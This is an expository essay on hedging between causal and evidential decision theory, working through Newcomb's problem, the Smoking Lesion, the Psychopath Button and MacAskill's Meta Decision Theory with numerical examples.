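# Decision-theoretic uncertainty: hedging between causal and evidential decision theory

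## Causal and evidential decision theory, and three cases that divide them

Decision theory is the study of how a rational person chooses when the results of the choice are uncertain. Its standard advice is to maximise expected value. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the act with the largest total. Philosophers have argued for half a century, without agreement, over which probability to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) weights each outcome by how likely the act is to bring it about, while evidential decision theory (EDT) weights it by how probable it is given that the agent does the act. The two theories agree on almost all ordinary choices but give opposite advice in some cases, most of them contrived.

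Someone who follows this dispute with an open mind may well remain unsure who is right, and will still have choices to make. In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, William MacAskill (2016) proposed that decision theory should take this doubt into account. Decision-theoretic uncertainty is uncertainty about which first-order decision theory is correct. A first-order theory, such as CDT or EDT, tells people how to act when they are uncertain about the world. On MacAskill's proposal, a person weights each theory's valuation of an act by her credence (her degree of belief) in that theory. She may then hedge, following the theory she believes less because much more is at stake if it is correct. Judging whether that is sensible requires knowing what the theories disagree about.

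### Two ways of supposing an act

EDT tells the agent to choose the act A with the highest evidential expected value:

EEV(A) = Σ P(O given A) × V(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and V(O) is how much the agent values each one. CDT replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, and tells the agent to choose the act with the highest causal expected value:

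CEV(A) = Σ P(if A were done, O would result) × V(O)

The two probabilities are easy to confuse. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes them with an example from the Second World War. If Germany had built a nuclear weapon in 1944, Hitler would probably have used it. But if a historian discovered that Germany did have one in 1944, she would conclude that something had prevented its use, perhaps sabotage, because she knows that no German bomb fell. Under CDT, the agent considers what would happen if she performed an act, as in the first case, while under EDT she considers what she would expect on learning that she performs it, as the historian does with her discovery.

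The two theories usually recommend the same act. Studying raises a student's chance of passing an exam, so learning that she studied is evidence that she passed. The theories disagree when an act is a symptom of something the agent cares about but cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast between auspicious acts, which are signs of good outcomes, and efficacious acts, which cause them.

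Causal decision theorists have written their formula in several ways, but one shortcut is enough for the cases below. If a fact is already settled and the act cannot change it, CDT evaluates every act using the agent's current unconditional credence in that fact.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two theories conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would take that box alone.

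Say that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that the chooser values money in proportion to its amount. Then:

EEV(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EEV(two boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT favours one box by $979,000. For CDT the chooser needs only her present credence that the million is there. Call it p:

CEV(one box) = p × $1,000,000

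CEV(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

CDT favours two boxes by $1,000, whatever p is. MacAskill first set out the argument at length in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), where he stipulates perfect correlations rather than the 99% used here. The difference doesn't change either recommendation. With these sums, EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, and CDT favours two boxes at any accuracy.

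One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the million is already either in the box or not. Schwarz illustrates their argument with a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The chooser knows this without hearing the advice, so two-boxers conclude that the chooser should take both. They also argue that the wealth of people who take one box doesn't show that taking one box is the better choice, just as the wealth of people who fly business class doesn't show that buying a more expensive ticket makes people rich.

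Both arguments have force, so the case settles little. MacAskill notes in the thesis that people's intuitions about it vary strongly, and that philosophers therefore tend to look to other examples to decide between the theories.

### The Smoking Lesion

In the 1950s, according to Schwarz, tobacco companies responded to the evidence on lung cancer by suggesting that a genetic disposition causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. This is false, but philosophers have turned it into a thought experiment, which is the standard example against EDT. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, a draft of a paper published in 2007) gives the following version. Susan has to choose whether to smoke. As she knows, lung cancer is much more common among smokers than among non-smokers, but the whole of that link comes from an underlying condition (the lesion that gives the case its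 name), which tends to cause both the smoking and the cancer. Among people who have the condition, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people who don't have it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer.

Egan gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Smoking adds 1 to Susan's utility and cancer subtracts 22. The chance that she gets cancer is 60% given that she smokes and 10% given that she does not.

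EEV(smoke) = 1 − 0.6 × 22 = −12.2

EEV(abstain) = −0.1 × 22 = −2.2

So EDT favours abstaining by 10. For CDT, let c be Susan's present credence that she will get cancer. The causal expected value of smoking is 1 − 22c and that of abstaining is −22c, so CDT favours smoking by 1, the value of the pleasure.

Egan thinks it is clear that Susan should smoke, and most writers on the case agree. Abstaining would spare her bad news but would not change her chance of cancer.

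Some defenders of EDT deny that it forbids smoking here. The lesion presumably works by giving Susan a desire to smoke, they argue, so once she has noticed that desire (the "tickle") and taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about cancer. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, extends this tickle defence with a model of how deliberation proceeds, and finds that the two theories agree more widely than philosophers had thought, though not in every case.

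### The Psychopath Button

Egan accepted the lesion case as fatal to EDT, but argued that CDT also has a fatal counterexample, which he credits to David Braddon-Mitchell. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without psychopaths, but he would far rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. The case also requires that Paul start out nearly certain that he is not a psychopath. Egan leaves this out when he states the case, but MacAskill includes it in the thesis, as does Schwarz in a discussion of the example.

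The numbers here are again invented. Paul assigns a value of 10 to ridding the world of psychopaths and surviving, −1,000 to his own death, and 0 to not pressing the button. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1% beforehand and 95% given that he presses.

CEV(press) = 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99

EEV(press) = 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1,000 = −949.5

CDT favours pressing by 8.99 and EDT favours refraining by 949.5. Egan judges that pressing would be irrational, and he reports that nearly everyone agrees. He is more cautious about a companion case in the same paper, where a lesion causes both attempts at murder and bad aim, because some people do not share the intuition there. The reports are nearly unanimous about the button, but they are philosophers' accounts of their own and their colleagues' reactions, not survey results.

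According to Egan, the same feature of CDT makes it right about Susan and wrong about Paul. CDT holds fixed the agent's present credences about what depends on what. This stops Susan from treating a cigarette as bad news about her lungs, but it also stops Paul from using what pressing would reveal about him. But Susan's smoking is evidence of a harm that it does not cause, whereas Paul's pressing is evidence about what pressing would cause, since the button will kill him if he is a psychopath. Egan holds that it is irrational, given two options, to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, unless the unlikely good result is good enough. A person could refuse to press on that ground and still reject EDT entirely.

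Paul's judgement about pressing is also unstable. His credences are coherent only if he thinks it very unlikely that he will press. The chance that he is a psychopath who presses is 95% of the chance that he presses, and it cannot exceed his overall 0.1% chance of being a psychopath, so his credence that he will press can be at most about one in 950. As he starts to lean towards pressing, his credence that he is a psychopath has to rise, and once it passes about 1%, CDT recommends against pressing. If he then draws back, he becomes more confident that he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks attractive again. According to MacAskill's thesis, James Joyce defends CDT by arguing that Paul's deliberation settles at a point where pressing and refraining have equal causal expected value. But a tie makes pressing permissible, and the common intuition is that pressing is a mistake. The tickle defence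 does not obviously reconcile CDT and EDT here either. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applied Huttegger's model to another problem in which each option looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it, and found that the model reconciles the two theories there only with questionable further assumptions.

### A conflict of intuitions, and an idea from ethics

The table below compares the three cases. The units in its two lower rows are arbitrary, so margins can be compared only within a row.

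| Case | EDT favours | CDT favours | Common intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box, by $979,000 | two boxes, by $1,000 | divided |
| Smoking Lesion | abstaining, by 10 | smoking, by 1 | smoke |
| Psychopath Button | refraining, by 949.5 | pressing, by 8.99 | refrain |

Someone who shares the usual intuitions agrees with CDT about the lesion and with EDT about the button, so accepting either theory means giving up one of those verdicts. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that Egan's cases, including the button, refute CDT only if the familiar Newcomb cases already do. He may be right about refutation, but this doesn't explain the pattern of intuitions, and a causal decision theorist who readily takes both boxes may well hesitate to press the button. Egan rejected both theories and wished he had a third to offer.

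MacAskill starts from a similar predicament in ethics. In his thesis, he imagines a doctor with one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a human and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as human welfare. Curing the human completely is worth 100 on either view. Curing both chimpanzees instead is worth 0 on the first view and 200 on the second. If she splits the vial, the human recovers almost completely and the chimpanzees partly, which is worth 99 on the first view and 199 on the second. (MacAskill's table gives 0 for treating only the human on the second view, apparently a slip, since he says that the doctor is certain of the 100.) The doctor knows that splitting the vial is not the best act on either view, but it still seems the right thing for her to do, because each of the other options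 risks a serious wrong for a very small gain.

The general rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of an act's choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by the agent's credence in each theory. An act's choiceworthiness according to a theory is how strongly the theory favours it, all things considered. For the doctor, the averages are 100 for curing the human, 100 for curing the chimpanzees and 149 for splitting the vial. The rule treats doubt about morality just as expected value treats doubt about facts. It requires a common scale for comparing the theories, and the thesis lists this as one of the two main problems for the view. MacAskill later developed the idea with Toby Ord in a 2019 article, and the second chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) draws heavily on that article.

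Replacing the two views about chimpanzees with EDT and CDT gives the rule that MacAskill calls Meta Decision Theory. Nozick's *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) had already proposed giving weight to both theories, although Nozick did not mean the weights as measures of doubt. MacAskill says in the thesis that he and Ord came up with the idea independently, in conversation, before finding it in Nozick. In March 2013 he posted an abstract of a draft paper, *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, on LessWrong for comment. The full argument became chapter 6 of the thesis in February 2014, and the article appeared under that chapter's title in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2016. According to its abstract, MacAskill only briefly motivates taking decision-theoretic uncertainty into account, and argues that if people should do so, the dispute between CDT and EDT looks different, and better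 for CDT.

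## How Meta Decision Theory weighs the two theories

Meta Decision Theory (MDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the highest meta expected value:

MEV(A) = Σ C(D) × V_D(A)

The sum runs over decision theories D. C(D) is her credence in D, and V_D(A) is the value of the act according to D. In the thesis, MacAskill accepts that she should have some credence in theories other than CDT and EDT, but he leaves them out for simplicity. If her credence in EDT is e and the rest goes to CDT, then:

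MEV(A) = e × EEV(A) + (1 − e) × CEV(A)

### The threshold for following EDT

Suppose that EDT favours one act by a margin S_E, and CDT favours the other by a margin S_C. EDT's act has the higher meta expected value when e × S_E is greater than (1 − e) × S_C. The stakes ratio r is S_E divided by S_C, so dividing both sides by S_C gives e × r > 1 − e. Rearranged, the rule is to follow EDT when

e > 1/(1 + r)

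When the stakes are equal, r is 1 and the agent should follow the theory she finds more credible. When EDT has nine times as much at stake, the threshold is a 10% credence in EDT. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and money valued in proportion to its amount, r is 979, so the threshold is about 0.1%. Someone with 5% credence in EDT should therefore take one box, which beats taking both by 0.05 × $979,000 − 0.95 × $1,000 = $48,000. Under the rival rule, My Favourite Theory, she would follow the theory she finds most probable and take both.

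### Why the theories can share a scale

The sum is meaningful only if both theories measure value in the same units. This is a serious problem for moral theories, because a utilitarian and a believer in absolute rights may have no common measure of how wrong an act is. MacAskill thinks the problem is much easier for CDT and EDT, because they agree completely in the many cases where an outcome's probability given an act equals the probability that the act would bring it about. Those cases provide a way to calibrate one theory against the other.

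*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller argument that V_EDT = V_CDT. A decision theory tells people how to act on their values but does not supply those values. If a moral theory settles how good each outcome is, both decision theories start from the same figures. Some philosophers instead derive an agent's values from her preferences, using a theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected value. James Joyce proved a version that covers both theories, based on what the agent prefers on the supposition that something is true. EDT and CDT disagree about how to suppose an act, but supposing a tautology, such as that it will either rain or not, changes nothing in either theory, so the values derived from that supposition are the same for both.

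MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that this scale is rigged in favour of EDT, and compare it to a known problem in weighing total against average utilitarianism. If the stakes for those two theories are set equal in a world with one person, then in a world of n people they are n times as high for total utilitarianism, and average utilitarianism almost never determines the choice. They reply that on their scale the stakes can be higher for CDT. In their example, a chooser who will give her winnings to charity has an evil twin, who faces the same problem at half the amounts and will give his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin's choice always matches hers. CDT favours two boxes by $10,000, while EDT favours one box by only $4,800, because evidence that she will win more is also evidence that he will have more to spend against the charity.

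I think the argument succeeds for the value of outcomes, but MDT also assumes that, on each theory, the seriousness of a mistake is proportional to the expected value the agent gives up. Someone who thought every failure to maximise was equally irrational could accept V_EDT = V_CDT and still refuse to add up the margins.

### Reversing the stakes

Nozick noticed that judgements about Newcomb's problem change with the contents of the boxes. MacAskill developed Nozick's examples into a pair of cases with a perfect predictor. In High-Stakes Predictor I, the transparent box holds a stick of gum. If the predictor forecast that the chooser would take only the opaque box, that box holds a wish that will save a million terminally ill children. CDT favours taking both boxes to gain the gum, whereas EDT favours taking only the opaque box to save the children.

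In High-Stakes Predictor II, the transparent box holds a wish that will save a million children. If the predictor forecast that you would take only the opaque box, that box holds another such wish and a stick of gum. Otherwise it is empty. EDT favours one-boxing by a stick of gum, since both one-boxers and two-boxers save a million children, but only one-boxers get the gum. CDT favours two-boxing by a million lives, since also taking the transparent box saves a million more children whatever the opaque box holds.

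MacAskill thinks the chooser should clearly take one box in the first case and both boxes in the second. Neither theory alone gives both verdicts, but MDT does for anyone with even a small credence in each theory.

He then changes the stakes in the other two standard cases. In the new Smoking Lesion, the lesion makes people smoke before they are 35 and burst into flames on their 35th birthday, dying after hours of agony. Susan turns 35 tomorrow and has only a whimsical preference for a cigarette. CDT still recommends smoking, but MacAskill thinks she clearly should not. Some causal decision theorists told him that she should, and he suspects that their theory influenced their judgement, though they could suspect the same of him.

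The new Psychopath Button is set in 1890. Paul knows that the infant Hitler is a psychopath, what Hitler will do if he lives, and that there is exactly one other psychopath, possibly Paul himself. Paul is also terminally ill and values his last few hours only slightly more than Hitler's death, say at 11 against 10. With the earlier probabilities (a 0.1% chance that he is a psychopath, or 95% given that he presses), CDT favours pressing by 9.99 and EDT favours refraining by 0.45, so MDT recommends pressing unless Paul's credence in EDT is above about 96%. MacAskill agrees that he should press. This case is weaker evidence than the others, because a reader may want Paul to press for the sake of Hitler's victims, whatever Paul himself prefers.

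### The standard verdicts

The abstract of the 2016 article repeats the thesis's claim that hedging makes rational sense of the usual intuitions about the Smoking Lesion and Psychopath Button cases. To show this, MacAskill estimates the stakes ratios by asking what risks an agent would accept if the act caused the harm.

- **Newcomb's problem:** He would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1 million, which makes the ratio about 99:1.
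- **Smoking Lesion:** He imagines that Susan would smoke even if it carried a 1% chance of moving her from the low-risk group for cancer to the high-risk group, and would become indifferent at about 10%. That makes the ratio about 10:1.
- **Psychopath Button:** He imagines that Paul would refuse to kill all psychopaths if it meant firing a gun at his own head with one chamber in a hundred loaded. That makes the ratio higher than 99:1.

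The chance at which the agent becomes indifferent is also the threshold credence in EDT, because MDT substitutes the credence for the chance. The ratios fall in the same order as the intuitions, which favour CDT in the lesion case, are divided over Newcomb's problem and favour EDT in the button case. But the ratios are one philosopher's estimates, made with the theory already in mind, and their order depends partly on how much less a second thousand dollars is worth than the first. Without that discount, the ratio for Newcomb's problem goes back up to 979:1.

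The invented figures used earlier for the lesion and the button give ratios of 10 and about 106, close to MacAskill's. The table shows what MDT recommends on those figures at two levels of credence in EDT.

| Case | EDT threshold | At 5% credence in EDT | At 30% credence in EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking Lesion | 9.1% | smoke, by 0.45 | abstain, by 2.3 |
| Psychopath Button | 0.9% | refrain, by 38.9 | refrain, by 278.6 |

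With a 5% credence in evidential decision theory, MDT gives the usual verdicts that Susan should smoke and Paul should not press the button. At 30%, Paul still should not press, but Susan should no longer smoke. On these figures, MDT gives both usual verdicts only if the credence is between about 1% and 9%.

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 show that, of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, and 31% gave another answer. Among those who took a side, about 44% favoured one box. Someone who gave much weight to these philosophers' opinions might therefore put her credence in EDT well above 9%.

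However, survey respondents reported their choice, not the theory behind it. Some one-boxers hold theories other than EDT, and on MDT a philosopher with only 2% credence in EDT should take one box. The figures are therefore compatible with low credence in EDT, even among one-boxers. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that people's intuitions already follow MDT. At MacAskill's ratio of 99:1, a two-boxer who hedged would need a credence in EDT below 1%. That is remarkable confidence on a question that divides philosophers, so many two-boxers may not hedge.

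### Leftover doubt about the predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simpler explanation of the intuition in High-Stakes Predictor II, in a comment on the abstract that MacAskill posted on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had developed a rival decision theory that also favours one box in the standard problem. He argued that people cannot really imagine being certain that the predictor is perfect, and that with a million lives at stake, a tiny doubt is enough to justify taking both boxes. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) makes a related point about the original problem: a chooser who cannot rule out that her choice influences the prediction has reason to take only the opaque box.

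The thesis considers this kind of explanation. MacAskill replies that his intuitions would stay the same if the lives of 10,000 children replaced the stick of gum, so that a negligible doubt could no longer tip the balance. But the doubt still need not be large. Suppose that the predictor in High-Stakes Predictor II has a 1% chance of error:

EEV(one box) = 0.99 × 1,010,000 = 999,900 lives

EEV(two boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 2,010,000 = 1,010,100 lives

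EDT now recommends two boxes without hedging. In High-Stakes Predictor I, the relevant doubt is whether the choice causes the wish to be in the box. If a causal decision theorist assigns this a 1% probability, taking one box gains 0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900 expected lives and loses 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,900. The two options tie, and any higher probability favours taking one box.

If the choice did influence the contents as strongly as the correlation suggests, causal and evidential expected value would be the same. A causal decision theorist with credence q in that possibility therefore calculates q × EEV + (1 − q) × CEV, which is the MDT formula with q in place of her credence in EDT. This is why the tie falls at 1%, and why the two explanations predict the same sensitivity to stakes. It also weakens MacAskill's other reply, that he can drop the extreme cases and rely only on the differences in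 stakes ratio between the three standard ones, because the effect of leftover doubt would also vary with those differences.

MDT does have the advantage of using one credence throughout, whereas leftover doubt has to take a different form in each case. It is hard to believe that anyone suspects that pressing the button would turn Paul into a psychopath. A reader might instead doubt that a man who is tempted to press it could be 99.9% sure he isn't a psychopath already. On the earlier figures, a 1% chance that he is one is enough to make pressing the worse choice under CDT.

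Experiments could distinguish between the explanations by keeping the stakes fixed and varying how firmly the story rules out causal influence. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* offers some evidence of this kind. Most people took one box in its first study, but most took two in its second, which more firmly ruled out the choice affecting the earlier prediction. The paper attributes the change to that difference, and if that is right, doubt about causation explains much ordinary one-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues mention their own study, in which people were more likely to take one box when EDT had more at stake than CDT. They give no figures, and both explanations predict that result.

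### Joyce's equilibrium

Joyce defends CDT with a different account of the button case, on which Paul's deliberation ends in a tie between pressing and refraining. MacAskill allows that CDT may imply this, but disputes that the tie explains the intuitions. Joyce would also need a separate explanation for High-Stakes Predictor I and the burning birthday, because CDT's advice in those cases is the same however long the agent deliberates.

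The account also requires Paul to have time to revise his beliefs. MacAskill imagines a button wired to Paul's brain that kills all psychopaths as soon as Paul begins to intend to press it. Paul then has to rely on his initial credences, and CDT recommends forming the intention, yet this seems no wiser than pressing the ordinary button. MacAskill's most important objection is that a tie still permits pressing. MDT rules out pressing, since at 5% credence in EDT it favours refraining by a wide margin.

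Joyce draws on psychological research into biases to suggest that the intuition may be unreliable. A causalist could add that pressing the button cannot make Paul a psychopath, and that he begins almost certain he would survive. MacAskill answers that we should prefer an explanation on which the intuition is rational, unless the case for explaining it away is very strong. Joyce also points out that other philosophers had published cases with the same structure before Egan. MacAskill thinks those cases caused less alarm because less was at stake in them according to EDT.

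### Nozick's pluralism

Nozick used the same weighted sum but interpreted it differently. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, Nozick calls the weights "measures of the legitimate force of each principle". On this view, the correct theory of rational choice gives weight to both CDT and EDT. MacAskill objects that Nozick doesn't explain where the weights come from or why the two kinds of value should be added. MDT avoids both objections because its weights are credences, and adding the weighted values gives an expectation.

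MacAskill's other objection uses the Four-Box Predictor, a case suggested by Toby Ord in which the chooser faces both high-stakes problems at once. She always takes boxes A and C, which are opaque. She must decide whether to also take box B, which holds gum, and whether to also take box D, which holds a wish that saves a million children. A holds a wish only if the predictor predicted that she would leave B, and C holds a wish and some gum only if it predicted that she would leave D. The table shows how far each option falls short of the best one according to each theory.

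| Boxes taken | Loss according to EDT | Loss according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | none | a million lives and a stick of gum |
| A, B and C | a million lives, less a stick of gum | a million lives |
| A, C and D | a stick of gum | a stick of gum |
| all four | a million lives | none |

MDT recommends A, C and D. Like the doctor who splits the vial, the chooser knows that this is not the best option on either theory, but it is the only one that avoids risking a million lives for almost nothing. Nozick's view can recommend the same boxes. But according to MacAskill, MDT also allows for another sense in which she ought to do what the correct first-order theory recommends, which is to take either A and C alone or all four. On Nozick's view there is no sense in which she ought to do either, and MacAskill thinks this misdescribes her situation.

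A pluralist might not be troubled by that. She can say that taking A and C is best in one respect and taking all four is best in another, and that the chooser has to balance the two. Her view also avoids the regress that threatens MDT, as a LessWrong commenter noted. The two views lead to different choices once the chooser's opinions change. If the chooser became certain that CDT was correct, then under MDT she should take all four boxes, while under Nozick's theory she should still leave the gum.

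## Whether hedging favours the causal or the evidential theory

In the abstract of the 2016 article, MacAskill promises "strong new arguments" for preferring the causal approach. The thesis gives two, one that reinterprets people's intuitions about Newcomb's problem and one that answers the best-known argument for one-boxing. In 2021, he and four co-authors used hedging to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that altruists should usually act as EDT recommends even if they doubt EDT.

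### What one-boxing intuitions show

A hedger takes one box in the standard problem even if she has little credence in EDT, so her inclination to do so is poor evidence that EDT is correct. In the thesis, MacAskill suggests that a fairer test is a case in which the same amount is at stake under both theories. In his example, the transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $20 or nothing.

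| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $20 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $30 | $10 |

With a perfect predictor, EDT favours one box by $10 and CDT favours two boxes by $10. MacAskill, who used to call himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", feels almost no inclination to take one box in this case, and starts to feel it only when the opaque box might hold twenty times as much as the transparent one. EDT's margin is then nineteen times CDT's, so if his intuitions follow MDT, his credence in EDT is about 5%. That is within the range (about 1% to 9%) in which MDT gave both usual verdicts on the lesion and the button. If leftover doubt about the predictor explains the switch instead, his intuitions don't support even 5%.

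The argument works less well against cases where people side with EDT although CDT has more at stake. One is Ahmed's Betting on the Past, which Sylvester Kollin describes in *ECL potential objections and FAQ*. You must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that earlier events have already determined that you will choose Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT arguably favours Bet 1, which pays $9 more either way. But if you take Bet 1, you can be confident that P is false and that you will lose $1, whereas if you take Bet 2, you can be confident of winning $1.

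EDT favours Bet 2 by only $2, so a hedger should take Bet 1 unless her credence in EDT is above about 82%. Kollin thinks taking Bet 1 is clearly irrational, and anyone who agrees can't explain that judgement by a small credence in EDT. MacAskill can reply as he does to a similar example of Ahmed's, which he sets aside as a problem for the usual formulation of CDT, not for the idea of causing the best consequences. Joyce has also questioned whether Betting on the Past is a genuine decision problem.

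### "Why Ain'cha Rich?" and the Meta Newcomb Problem

The other main argument for EDT, known as "Why Ain'cha Rich?", does not rely on intuitions about cases. It builds on the one-boxers' point that they leave Newcomb's problem richer. CDT therefore recommends an option that foreseeably gives people less of what they want, and the argument's proponents conclude that CDT cannot be correct. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor has arranged to reward irrationality. In 2014, MacAskill thought this reply incomplete because nobody had produced a convincing case that rewards people for *not* following EDT.

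He found one at the meta level by distinguishing two versions of MDT. Causal MDT weights each theory by the agent's credence that it would be true if she did the act. Nobody can change which decision theory is correct, so this is just her present credence:

CMEV(A) = Σ C(D) × V_D(A)

Evidential MDT uses her credence in the theory given that she does the act:

EMEV(A) = Σ C(D given A) × V_D(A)

The two versions differ only when an act is evidence about decision theory itself, which almost never happens. MacAskill's Meta Newcomb Problem is built so that it does. Sophie can save two million lives with the opaque box if it is full, and one million more with the transparent box. She is almost certain that the opaque box is full, but given that she takes both boxes, she is almost certain that it is empty. The values, in millions of lives, are roughly these:

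| | Value according to EDT | Value according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 2 | 2 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 3 |

Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. She believes that what typical people do in Newcomb cases is good evidence about which theory is correct, and that she is typical. Her credence in EDT will rise to 52% if she takes one box and fall to 40% if she takes both.

CMEV(one box) = 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 2 = 2

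CMEV(two boxes) = 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98

EMEV(one box) = 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × 2 = 2

EMEV(two boxes) = 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.2

Causal MDT recommends taking one box and evidential MDT recommends taking both. Sophie expects to save about one million lives by taking both boxes, not the 2.2 million, and two million by taking one. Following evidential MDT therefore foreseeably saves fewer lives.

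The credences need a small correction. They are consistent only if Sophie thinks she is about 92% likely to take one box, so she can't be much more than 92% sure that the opaque box is full. With that correction, CDT values the options at about 1.83 and 2.83, and neither recommendation changes.

### From the meta level back to CDT

MacAskill concludes that the correct version of MDT is very plausibly causal. He adds that it would be odd for the correct theory to be causal at the meta level but evidential at the first level, so the case also counts somewhat against EDT. In the thesis he claims only that the case weakens the "Why Ain'cha Rich?" argument "at least to some degree", a more modest claim than the one in the article's abstract.

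Even the first step is doubtful, because a small change to the story reverses the result. Suppose Sophie has learned that her instincts about such puzzles are usually wrong. Her credence in CDT is 51%, and it would rise to 52% if she took one box but fall to 40% if she took both. Taking one box is still worth 2 on either theory. On causal MDT, taking both is worth 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 3 = 2.02, so she should take both. On evidential MDT, taking both is worth 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 3 = 1.8, so she should take one. In this version, someone who follows causal MDT foreseeably saves fewer lives. MacAskill's case therefore shows that evidential MDT can do worse than causal MDT, but not that it generally does.

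An evidentialist can also object that Sophie loses lives because she gives weight to CDT. EDT itself recommends taking one box. Taking both boxes would make her more confident in the theory that assigns a high value to taking both, which misleads her but would not mislead someone certain of EDT.

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) offer a first-order case that would make this detour unnecessary. John's captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. Before any torture, they put him through two rounds. In each round a light flashes, red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that the light is red in any later round. His captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every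 time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

If John does not pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 90%. If he pays, he may be in the second round and seeing a red light that he paid for in the first, which would give him no new evidence about the coin. His credence in torture is therefore lower, about 86.7% in the version that Isaacs and Levinstein work out in full. Under EDT, he should pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture. But people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and they also lose a dollar or two.

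EDT fails here by the standard of "Why Ain'cha Rich?". Isaacs and Levinstein consider their case cleaner than earlier attempts, which relied on odd predictions or compared people with different beliefs. They accept that EDT's advice would plausibly change under a ratifiability requirement, which says that an agent must still endorse an act once she has decided on it, but they doubt that such requirements are defensible. Agents who follow EDT still end up richer in Newcomb's problem, so the argument now counts against both theories. It may favour functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent considers what would follow if her decision procedure had a different output. An agent who follows FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and keeps the dollar in John's cell.

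### The Evidentialist's Wager

The arguments so far concern how much credence EDT deserves, whereas *The Evidentialist's Wager* concerns how a person should act given whatever credence she has. MacAskill can therefore consistently defend both papers. For example, he could persuade someone to lower her credence in EDT to 1%, and then advise her to act on that 1%.

The argument starts from the size of the universe, which probably contains, now or in the future, very many agents who reason somewhat as you do and face similar problems. Your choice is evidence about theirs. If you are an altruist, you care how their choices turn out, so under EDT the good news about all of them adds to the value of your choice. You can't causally affect what they do, so the stakes under CDT don't change.

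MacAskill and colleagues work through a case called Moral Newcomb. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that you would take only that box.

EEV(one box) = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives

EEV(two boxes) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives

EDT favours one box by 8.8 lives and CDT favours two boxes by one life. A hedger with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT is therefore indifferent when EDT's margin is 99 lives, which is 11.25 times its current size. Even weakly correlated agents can raise the margin this far if there are enough of them. If your taking one box raises the probability that another agent does the same by only one percentage point, that agent adds 0.088 lives to EDT's margin, and 1,025 such agents bring it to 99 lives. The table extends the calculation to larger numbers.

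| Other agents, each correlated at 1% | EDT's margin | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.8 lives | 10.2% |
| 1,025 | 99 lives | 1% |
| 1 million | about 88,000 lives | about 0.001% |
| 1 billion | about 88 million lives | about 1 in 88 million |

For comparison, MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives of normal length. Only some of those people would resemble the chooser and face problems of this kind, but the wager works even if not many do.

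If the universe is infinite, ordinary arithmetic gives infinitely many saved lives whatever you do. MacAskill and colleagues therefore adopt a rule that compares acts over larger and larger regions of space and time. Under this rule, any credence in EDT above zero is enough for hedging to favour EDT. They concede that the rule conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one, and that infinite worlds may often be incomparable.

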